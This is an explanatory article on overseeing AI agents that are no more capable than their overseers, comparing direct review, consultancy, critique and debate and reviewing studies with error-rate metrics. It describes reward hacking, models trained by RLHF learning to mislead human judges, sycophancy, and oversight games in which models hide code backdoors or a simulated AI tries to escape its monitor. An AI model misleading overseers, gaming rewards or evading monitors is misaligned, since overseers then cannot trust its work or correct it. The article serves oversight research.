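# Supervising weakly capable AI agents: when a human or language-model overseer is enough and when debate is needed

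## What an overseer does, and three ways to arrange the work

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks for a person, such as writing and running code, searching documents or drafting reports. The overseer is the person or model that judges the agent's work. Research on how to judge such work well is called scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skill and time. Most of this research looks ahead to agents that are more capable than their overseers. Many agents are no more capable than their overseers on at least some tasks, and for those tasks a simpler arrangement may be enough, in which the overseer judges the work without first hearing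 two AI systems argue about it.

Suppose a public library runs a program that loops through its list of members and e-mails overdue notices. The program crashes whenever it reaches a member with no e-mail address on file. The librarian asks a coding agent for a fix, and the agent returns a patch (a set of changes to the program) that catches and suppresses the error. The program no longer crashes, but the agent has put the new lines around the whole loop instead of inside it. The program therefore silently stops at the first member without an address, and everyone further down the list gets no notice. Someone now has to decide whether to accept the patch.

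### Two jobs for a verdict

The overseer's yes or no may just decide whether the library installs the patch or sends it back. It may also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, an agent produces many pieces of work, each receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make whatever received high reward more likely.

The variants of this method differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from human judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a reward model that predicts them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the judging. Kenton, Janzer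 and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for instance, had a judge model vote eight times on each solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six approvals gave a reward of 0.75. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), as *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes it, an automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. A faulty answer can still pass if the check is too narrow. For example, a test that runs the library program on a single member without an address, and looks only for a crash, would give the faulty patch a reward of 1.

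That test also shows how reward hacking starts. In reward hacking, the agent learns to score well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. If the overseer approves every patch that makes an error message go away, training will produce an agent that hides errors. More generally, Lambert writes that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so optimising it too hard does damage. Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that tend to score too highly under flawed rewards.

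The two jobs call for different overseers, because mistakes cost different things. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report on an automated code reviewer that they trained at OpenAI. During training they want checks that catch as many errors as possible, and they put up with false alarms; the checks can also draw on extra information about the task. A reviewer in daily use has to cope with vague instructions, and developers will switch it off if it nags. So they want its comments to score as high as possible on

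$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of having a person check it, and *F* the damage from a false alarm. Say a warning about the library patch is 60% likely to be right, would save two hours of repairs, takes ten minutes to check, and wastes a further half hour if it is wrong. Its expected value is 72 − 10 − 12 = 50 minutes, and the reviewer should speak up. A remark about a misspelt comment would probably come out negative.

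In training, by contrast, approving wrong work (a false acceptance) is worse than rejecting good work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a false acceptance teaches the agent that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas rejecting good work only withholds a reward. A false acceptance in use lets one bad patch through, but in training it makes the agent more likely to produce another.

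Language models already accept or reject agents' work in deployed systems without a person involved. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that approves or denies actions that OpenAI's coding agent Codex attempts outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewing model, which denied seven.

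### Direct oversight, debate and the forms in between

In direct oversight, the overseer sees the task and the agent's work and judges the work without arguments from other systems. To oversee the patch directly, the librarian or a colleague who can program reads the changed lines, perhaps runs the program on a few made-up members, and decides whether the patch is correct. A language-model overseer is given the same material and the same question.

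Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compare debate with "direct question-answering", in which the judge model answers the question by itself and never sees any agent's work. This is a useful baseline for how well the overseer does the task, but despite the similar name, it isn't direct oversight in the sense above. The nearest equivalent in Elasky and colleagues' experiments is a condition in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer.

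In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer, the overseer may be able to ask it questions, and nobody argues the other side. For the library patch, the consultant might truthfully write that the crash no longer occurs, that the change is small and that the existing tests pass. Experimenters run consultancy in two ways. In the assigned version, the consultant has to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Kenton and colleagues chose this version in 2024 as a stand-in for the worst case of RLHF, where human feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the system defends whichever answer it chose. The assigned version is much harsher, so a protocol that beats it has not been shown to beat ordinary practice.

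Ordinary practice is often open consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in exactly this position. If the coding agent returns its patch with a paragraph on why the patch works, and the librarian reads the paragraph, direct oversight has already partly become consultancy.

With a single critique, a second model reads the patch and looks for faults. It might write, "If you run this on three members and the first has no address, the other two get no notice." The librarian can test that in a minute. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics of this sort at OpenAI because RLHF is limited by how well people can evaluate a model's output. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.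 The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, so the overseer has to check the critique too.

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, the overseer decides, and each system is rewarded for persuading the overseer. In the proposer-critic form that Elasky and colleagues use, the proposer produces a solution and argues for it, while the critic agrees or disagrees and argues for its own view. In the library patch example, the proposer might answer the critique by claiming that the new lines are inside the loop. The critic could then cite the lines where the loop and the error-catching begin, and the librarian, who could not have audited the program, would compare the two line numbers. During training, the overseer's verdict determines both systems' rewards. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, if the agent's reward is *r*, the critic receives 1 − *r*. The critic is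 therefore rewarded for persuading the overseer to reject a patch, whether the patch is good or bad.

### What makes an agent weakly capable

The capability gap is how far the agent exceeds the overseer on a given task. A weakly capable agent is one whose gap is small or negative. A rough estimate of the gap is the agent's success rate minus the overseer's when each attempts the same problems alone. Elasky and colleagues report these success rates for five pairs of models on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver infers a rule and fills in a grid.

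| Task | Agent | Overseer | Agent solves | Overseer solves | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 |

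Qwen3.5-35B is the weaker member of its pair in one row and the stronger in another, on the same problems. There is no agreed cut-off for a "small" gap, but the pairs about eight points apart are clearly closer to the case of a weakly capable agent than the pair fifty points apart.

The gap can also change while the overseer stays the same. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, the judge model solved about 67% of the held-out mathematics problems. The agent was weakly capable relative to its judge when training began, scoring slightly below that level, but it overtook the judge after a small amount of training.

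A weakly capable agent is easy to confuse with a weak overseer. Papers on oversight mostly use "weak" to describe a judge that is less capable than the agent, which is a positive gap. Here the agent is less capable than its overseer. Even a very small model, which is a weak overseer by general standards, may be more capable than the agent it checks.

An agent's overall benchmark score is also a poor guide to the gap between its ability and its overseer's on a particular task, because the agent may do poorly across a broad set of tasks and very well at that one. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, expects AI ability to have a "jagged edge", with much greater strength on tasks whose results are easy to verify, because those are the easiest to train on. A coding agent that muddles the library's lending rules might well write better database queries than the library's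 only programmer.

Some of what looks like a gap in skill is a gap in information. In some of their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues created this gap on purpose by showing an article to the debaters but not to the judge. It arises by accident when a code reviewer sees only the changed lines. If a loop starts further up the file, nobody can tell from the library patch alone whether the new lines enclose it. When Trębacz and colleagues let their reviewer read the whole code base and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. It makes sense to close the information gap first, because that doesn't require a second system to argue.

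### Checking and doing

Success rates like those in the table measure the ability to do a task, but an overseer only has to check the result, which is often much easier. A sudoku takes a long search to solve but only a moment to verify. In Wei's other main example, a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, yet any layperson can soon see whether it works. Preparation can make checking easier still. Reading code for errors is tedious, but a reviewer with a thorough set of tests can quickly assess any proposed solution. An overseer can therefore be worse than the agent at a task and still give sound verdicts on the agent's work.

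Code review provides some direct evidence for this. In 2025, Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer a small fraction of the computation that the coding agent had spent, and it still found a large share of the severe bugs that people had already confirmed. The test included only bugs that somebody had noticed, so it can't measure how well the reviewer finds others. As they reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

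The advantage shrinks or disappears for other tasks. Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. For agents that write software, the most important case is security. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* starts from the computer science result that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. One commenter draws a practical parallel, that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. The verifier has to rule out every possible attack, including any that the writer hid on purpose, while the writer has to build only one thing that works.

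Another participant concedes the point and replies that a correct claim that some code has a vulnerability is usually quite easy to verify. The claim that a program has no flaw is about all inputs, while the claim that it fails on a particular input is about only that one. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* relies on the same difference: people miss subtle bugs in a large code base but can much more readily judge whether a bug that a model points out is real. This is the main reason to expect a critic to help an overseer who is struggling alone. However, as a further comment in the thread points out, one can fix every problem the critic reports and still have no grounds for believing that none remain.

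### Why debate was proposed

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks that are too complicated for a human to judge directly. They arrange tasks by how much help the human needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and the system can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot doing a backflip. The human needs the most help with tasks where the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to detect. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that accompanied the paper, mentions an agent working in a computer-security environment and another that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

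The paper uses the board game Go to illustrate how argument could help in such cases. A novice cannot assess a move recommended by a program far stronger than any human. But the novice can have a second copy of the program play against that move until the game ends, and then count the score.

Debate was meant to help humans supervise work they cannot judge directly, so that reason for using it does not apply where they can. Agents trained to debate also use more computation than agents trained simply to answer, as OpenAI's 2018 post acknowledges. Seven years later, Buhl and colleagues still place the need for debate at the point where AI systems match or exceed human capabilities on a wide range of tasks. The 2018 post suggests that debate might reduce the number of human judgments needed to train weaker systems that humans can supervise, but it reports no experiment testing this.

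The "can still judge" condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because an overseer can be confident without meeting it. Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems debating where a person should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The person may find Bali the obvious choice until the first system points out that their passport will not arrive in time. The librarian who runs the patched program once, sees no crash and approves it is in the same position.

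## Testing whether an overseer can check the agent's work

The library can measure how reliable the librarian's approval is. It needs tasks for which someone has independently established the correct verdict (the ground truth). The agent attempts every task, the overseer judges every attempt without seeing the ground truth, and the experimenter compares the overseer's verdicts with the ground truth. For the overdue-notice program, the tasks could be bugs that a programmer fixed in past years, and the ground truth could come from thorough tests hidden from both the agent and the overseer. The overseer should have the same files, tools and minutes per patch that it will have in everyday use.

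### Counting both kinds of error

Besides false acceptances, the experimenter has to count false rejections, in which the overseer turns down right work. With the usual labels from statistics, every answer falls into one of four groups:

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN): false rejection |
| Answer is wrong | false positive (FP): false acceptance | true negative (TN) |

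The two error rates are

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN}$$

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 of an agent's answers to easy tasks and 1,000 to hard ones. The agent is right 80% of the time on the easy tasks and 40% on the hard ones. The overseer accepts 95% of the right answers in both cases, but it accepts 30% of the wrong answers to easy tasks and 60% to hard ones.

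| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 760 of 800 | 380 of 400 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 60 of 200 | 360 of 600 |
| All answers accepted | 820 | 740 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 7.3% | 48.6% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 62% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| MCC | 0.68 | 0.39 |

On the hard tasks, an approved answer is about as likely to be wrong as right. The overseer's extra mistakes explain only part of this. If the overseer had still accepted only 30% of the wrong answers to hard tasks, it would have approved 560 answers, and 180 of them (32%) would have been wrong. When the agent gets more answers wrong, a much larger share of the approved answers are wrong, even if the overseer's skill stays the same.

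The last three rows of the table compress the four counts into one number. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the easiest to misread. An overseer that approved every easy answer without looking would have an accuracy of 80%. Macro-F1 exposes this overseer, because it averages one score for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong answers:

$$F1_{\text{right}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F1_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}$$

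$$\text{macro-F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{right}} + F1_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

The overseer that approves everything has an F1 of 0.89 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the mix of right and wrong answers varied between their settings, and because judges tended to agree with a proposer who argued unopposed. When shown only the problem and the answer, two of the judge models approved too many wrong answers, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many right ones.

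The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth:

$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FN \cdot FP}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(FP+TN)(TP+FP)(FN+TN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) argues that accuracy and F1 can greatly overstate performance on unbalanced data, while MCC is high only if the classifier does well in all four groups. Kenton and colleagues adopted MCC for their 2026 training experiments partly because it can reveal reward hacking whether the judge errs towards approving or towards rejecting. MCC also depends less on the agent than the share of bad approvals does. In the variant above, where the overseer keeps its 30% false acceptance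 rate on hard tasks, MCC is 0.64, close to the 0.68 for easy tasks.

None of these scores can replace the two error rates. On a test set of 500 right and 500 wrong answers, an overseer that accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones has the same MCC (0.67) and macro-F1 as an overseer that accepts 70% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The second, stricter overseer is usually the better choice if the verdicts are used as a training reward, because a false acceptance then does more harm than a false rejection.

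The number of wrong answers in the collection limits how precisely one can estimate the false acceptance rate. An observed rate of 30% has a margin of error of about six percentage points with 200 wrong answers, and about twenty with 20. Testing an overseer on an agent that rarely fails therefore requires a large sample, or one with extra failures added. The overseer's error rates on a sample with added failures also apply to everyday work of the same kind, but the share of wrong work among the approvals doesn't, so the experimenter has to recompute it from the agent's real success rate.

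### Why the overseer's own score won't do

A simpler test is to give the overseer the tasks and count how many it solves. The capability gaps in the earlier table come from this kind of test, which is somewhat useful as a rough guide. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning and then judge one another's solutions. Averaged over all problems, the better solvers were also the better judges.

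However, an overseer's error rates depend on whose work it is judging, not only on its own solve rate. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, but only 17% of those from the far stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so it is unlikely that the stronger model's errors were harder to spot because they came from harder problems. Their case studies suggest instead that weak models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong models carry an early mistake consistently through an otherwise tidy solution.

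Weakly capable agents make the mistakes that are easiest to catch, but an overseer more capable than the agent can still accept many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about a third of the wrong solutions from a model one-ninth its size.

The difficulty of the problem had a different effect. On harder problems, overseers rejected more right answers, but there was no clear trend in how many wrong answers they caught. Overseers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one in front of them. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the overseer's own solution. (The worked example has the opposite pattern, with false rejections steady at 5% and false acceptances doubling. Which error grows is something one has to measure.)

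A better solver is not always a better overseer. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the two correct-verdict rates rose at first with the overseer's solving ability, then levelled off at around 65%. In the other two subjects it barely rose. When the agent was strong, replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as overseer made little difference, because neither caught many of the errors. These models are well behind current ones, so the exact percentages are dated. The finding that an overseer's performance depends on the agent is more durable, since it appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every overseer.

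Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that better solvers were more accurate judges overall. However, they were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers that they or a model in the same family had produced, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. So two overseers with equal solve rates may differ considerably in how well they check the same agent's work, depending on how closely each resembles the agent.

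The same study proposes a measure called verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the agent's success rate without an overseer. It estimates how much better the results get if the agent keeps trying until the overseer accepts an answer. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Verifier gain is a good guide to whether an overseer is better than none, but not to whether its approvals can be trusted. In the worked example, the gain is similar on easy and hard tasks (12.7 and 11.4 percentage points), although 7% of the answers the overseer approves are wrong on the easy tasks and 49% on the hard ones.

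Experiments on debate also have to distinguish the ability to solve problems from the ability to judge answers. In Elasky and colleagues' study, models that solved 60–74% of the problems alone gave correct verdicts on 76–91% of the proposed answers. The benefit of debate correlated with the gap between critic and overseer in judging ability rather than in solving ability.

### Borrowing the ground truth from experts

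To test an overseer, someone else has to supply the correct verdicts to compare with the overseer's. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

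The design simulates a future in which no human is expert enough to grade the work. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* argues that if an oversight method raises non-experts to expert level, that is some evidence that it would raise experts above their own level.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from specialist exams and others about a story of roughly 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult. In one condition they could question a chat assistant that was often wrong.

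| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs did better than the people alone and the model alone, but worse than the experts. The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% of the time on the stories. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims that they could not check.

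Bowman and colleagues left out two of their ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. The model was weakly capable relative to those two, so they could not serve as the less capable overseers that a sandwiching experiment requires. It was more capable than the other eight on the same kind of questions.

The experiment used an existing answer key in place of live experts and showed participants the right answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. It also scored answers that people worked out with the model, so it did not measure the false acceptance rate for finished work. To measure that rate, researchers could keep the same three groups and have the non-experts accept or reject work the model has already finished.

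### Rating overseers against agents

Testing every overseer on every agent soon becomes expensive. It would help to be able to predict the outcome from the general ability of each. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, attempt this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They set up games between a "Guard", which is the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat oversight. From the results, each model gets one rating as Guard ($E_G$) and another as Houdini ($E_H$), such that the Guard's chance of winning is

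$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compare these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They expect a model's game rating to stay flat until it can play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once it plays perfectly.

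They applied this to four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge picks between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program and the Guard tries to find it. In Wargames, a simulated AI system tries to escape from a company and a monitor tries to stop it.

| Game | As general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
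|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge improves, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | both improve, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | monitor improves, escaping system stays almost level | 9.4% |

Success generally falls as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% in the last column is barely above chance, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the rates can't be compared directly across games.

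The percentages are also extrapolations, because the models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a gap of 400. They describe a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The whole chain fails if any step fails, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time would together succeed 51% of the time.

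More capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This held on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, neither the judge's capability nor the debaters' made much difference. Each set had only 20 question-answer pairs.

In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker Houdinis. This is more reassuring than Zhou and colleagues' finding about honest mistakes, but the backdoors were simple and often obvious to humans. The scoring also favors the Guard, which wins whenever the Houdini fails to build a valid backdoor and would never lose if it flagged every program. A test for practical use would have to include clean programs and count how many the overseer rejects.

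### Where agents are still weak

On tasks whose answers a computer can check, agents of 2026 are seldom weak relative to people. Elasky and colleagues write that the best current training methods produce performance that rivals the best humans in such domains, and that models now succeed at tasks involving complicated programming, broad knowledge and graduate-level science. Terminal-Bench V2 is a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a perfect overseer choosing among the attempts of all the agents on the benchmark's leaderboard would get 98.9% of the tasks right. A task counts as solved if any one of the pooled attempts succeeds, so this figure is not a single agent's success rate. For nearly every task, some agent has already produced a correct solution, and the overseer has to recognise it. Ordinary language-model judges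 often can't, because they give competing complex solutions the same score.

Agents lag in what Elasky and colleagues call fuzzier domains, such as creative writing and designing scientific experiments. A librarian may well be better than the agent at planning a summer reading scheme for local children, and on that task would be overseeing a weakly capable agent in the full sense. The same librarian is probably far worse than the agent at repairing the program that sends overdue notices. A language-model overseer can come from the same generation as the agent, so the gap between them may be small even on tasks where both are better than most people.

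### What the test misses

This pattern makes the test hard to apply, because the tasks where people are most likely to be ahead of the agent, such as the reading scheme, have no answer key. Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because they could compare each verdict with the truth, and they leave open whether their results extend to less clearly defined work. An overseer's record on code is weak evidence of how well it would judge a reading scheme.

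The library has three partial substitutes. It could ask several experienced children's librarians to grade a sample of plans, although they may disagree and share the same blind spots. It could wait and see how many children turn up, but that takes a summer, and turnout depends on much besides the plan. Or it could plant faults in good plans, such as a budget that does not add up, and see whether the overseer notices, but this measures false acceptance only for the kinds of fault it thought to plant.

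An answer key may contain errors. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with automated tests, they learned from the transcripts that some tests did not match the task descriptions, and they compiled a corrected version. If the key is faulty, an overseer that rightly rejects a bad program can appear to have rejected a good one.

The tasks in most of these studies are also shorter than an agent's real work. Zhou and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues all had overseers judge one answer to one problem. A coding agent may edit a dozen files over several hours, and the overseer's comments influence what it does next. Lu and colleagues suggest future research on such extended exchanges.

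Finally, the error rates apply only to the agent that produced the answers. They may understate the errors an overseer would make with an agent that is trying to deceive it or has trained on its verdicts. Engels and colleagues could study deception only by instructing models to deceive. An ordinary upgrade can also invalidate the error rates, as the fall from 68% to 17% shows, so if the library replaces its coding agent with a stronger one, it has to test the librarian again.

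## Relying on a human overseer alone

An overseer who passes such a test can decide alone, and there are good reasons to let a person do so. The librarian who approves the patch also answers to the members if the notices stop, and knows that the program should skip a member without an address and write to everyone else. A second AI system may not know this, and somebody would have to test it too, because it makes errors of its own. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that both the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST treat human oversight as a primary safety mechanism for high-stakes uses.

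If the agent is weakly capable, the person can also test the work or redo it. For the library patch, the librarian could try the program on three members, the first without an address, and save the notices to a file instead of sending them. The file should contain two notices, which the librarian can count without reading any code. Redoing the work is more thorough, but it takes as long as not using the agent, so it makes sense only for a sample of the work.

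Some general evidence suggests that people help most when they are better at the task than the AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. The combination beat both the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better at the task, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many tested people and AI working jointly rather than people judging finished work.

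### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong work and how this changes after RLHF, which trains a model on rewards that imitate human approval. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a competition-style problem, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

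Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every output during training, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they first observed that the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so during training they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

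| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| False acceptance rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase.

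The trained models' mistakes were harder to see. Before training, a model might start by defending answer A and end by defending B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so the students gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and made more mistakes.

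Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. Other researchers found in the code that training cut each story to its first few hundred tokens (word fragments), so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were given none of the story, so the model could gain reward only by sounding right. When these researchers gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. They reran only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the human study. Wen replied that many companies cut text in the same way, and that a reward model without the story imitates a person who has no time to read it.

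So the size of the increase is doubtful, at least for the stories. But the false acceptance rates were already high before RLHF, at 30% to 47%, even though people were judging the work of small models. Readers with no time limit wrote the answer key for the stories, so people could evidently do the task, but three minutes wasn't enough for them to check someone else's answer.

There is other evidence that human approval is an unreliable sign of correctness. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from Anthropic, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In the experiments in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share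 of replies with a top satisfaction rating to over 80%, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) all became more common. This is weaker evidence about false acceptance than the figures from Wen and colleagues, because being satisfied with a reply is not the same as judging it correct.

### The pull of a stated answer

A person with more time can look things up, but usually only after seeing the agent's answer. Recchia and colleagues studied how seeing the answer first affects judgment. They wrote questions with two possible answers on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), so that few participants would already know the answers.

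In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" (75% were correct), and revised their probabilities. Next they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

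The research questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference chance could easily explain. Specialists looked at the cases where GPT-4 was wrong and thought only 39% of its research questions there were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, online research on average made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Several participants explained that they had concluded the AI was right because they found nothing that contradicted it. The 39 participants who could earn an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right also became more confident in wrong answers.

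People could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. In an earlier experiment, 192 participants each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, a weaker model. Recchia and colleagues measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to its alternative's. Participants moved towards the model's answer by an average of 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would end at 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. The model answered exactly one of each participant's questions wrongly, and only 72 of the 192 participants ended up favouring the correct answer to that question.

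In that first experiment, half of the participants also read arguments from the model for both answers before the discussion, which is close to a one-round debate. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the model by itself. The overall advantage over the other participants was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who read the arguments were less influenced by the model's answer and, in an exploratory analysis, did better on the questions the model got wrong.

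People who saw GPT-4's answers could not filter out its errors, even though the capability gap between them and the agent was only about two points. The estimate of the gap comes from ten other people who did the main experiment's online research without seeing an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may pull both good and bad researchers towards the agent's level, but ten people are too few to show this.

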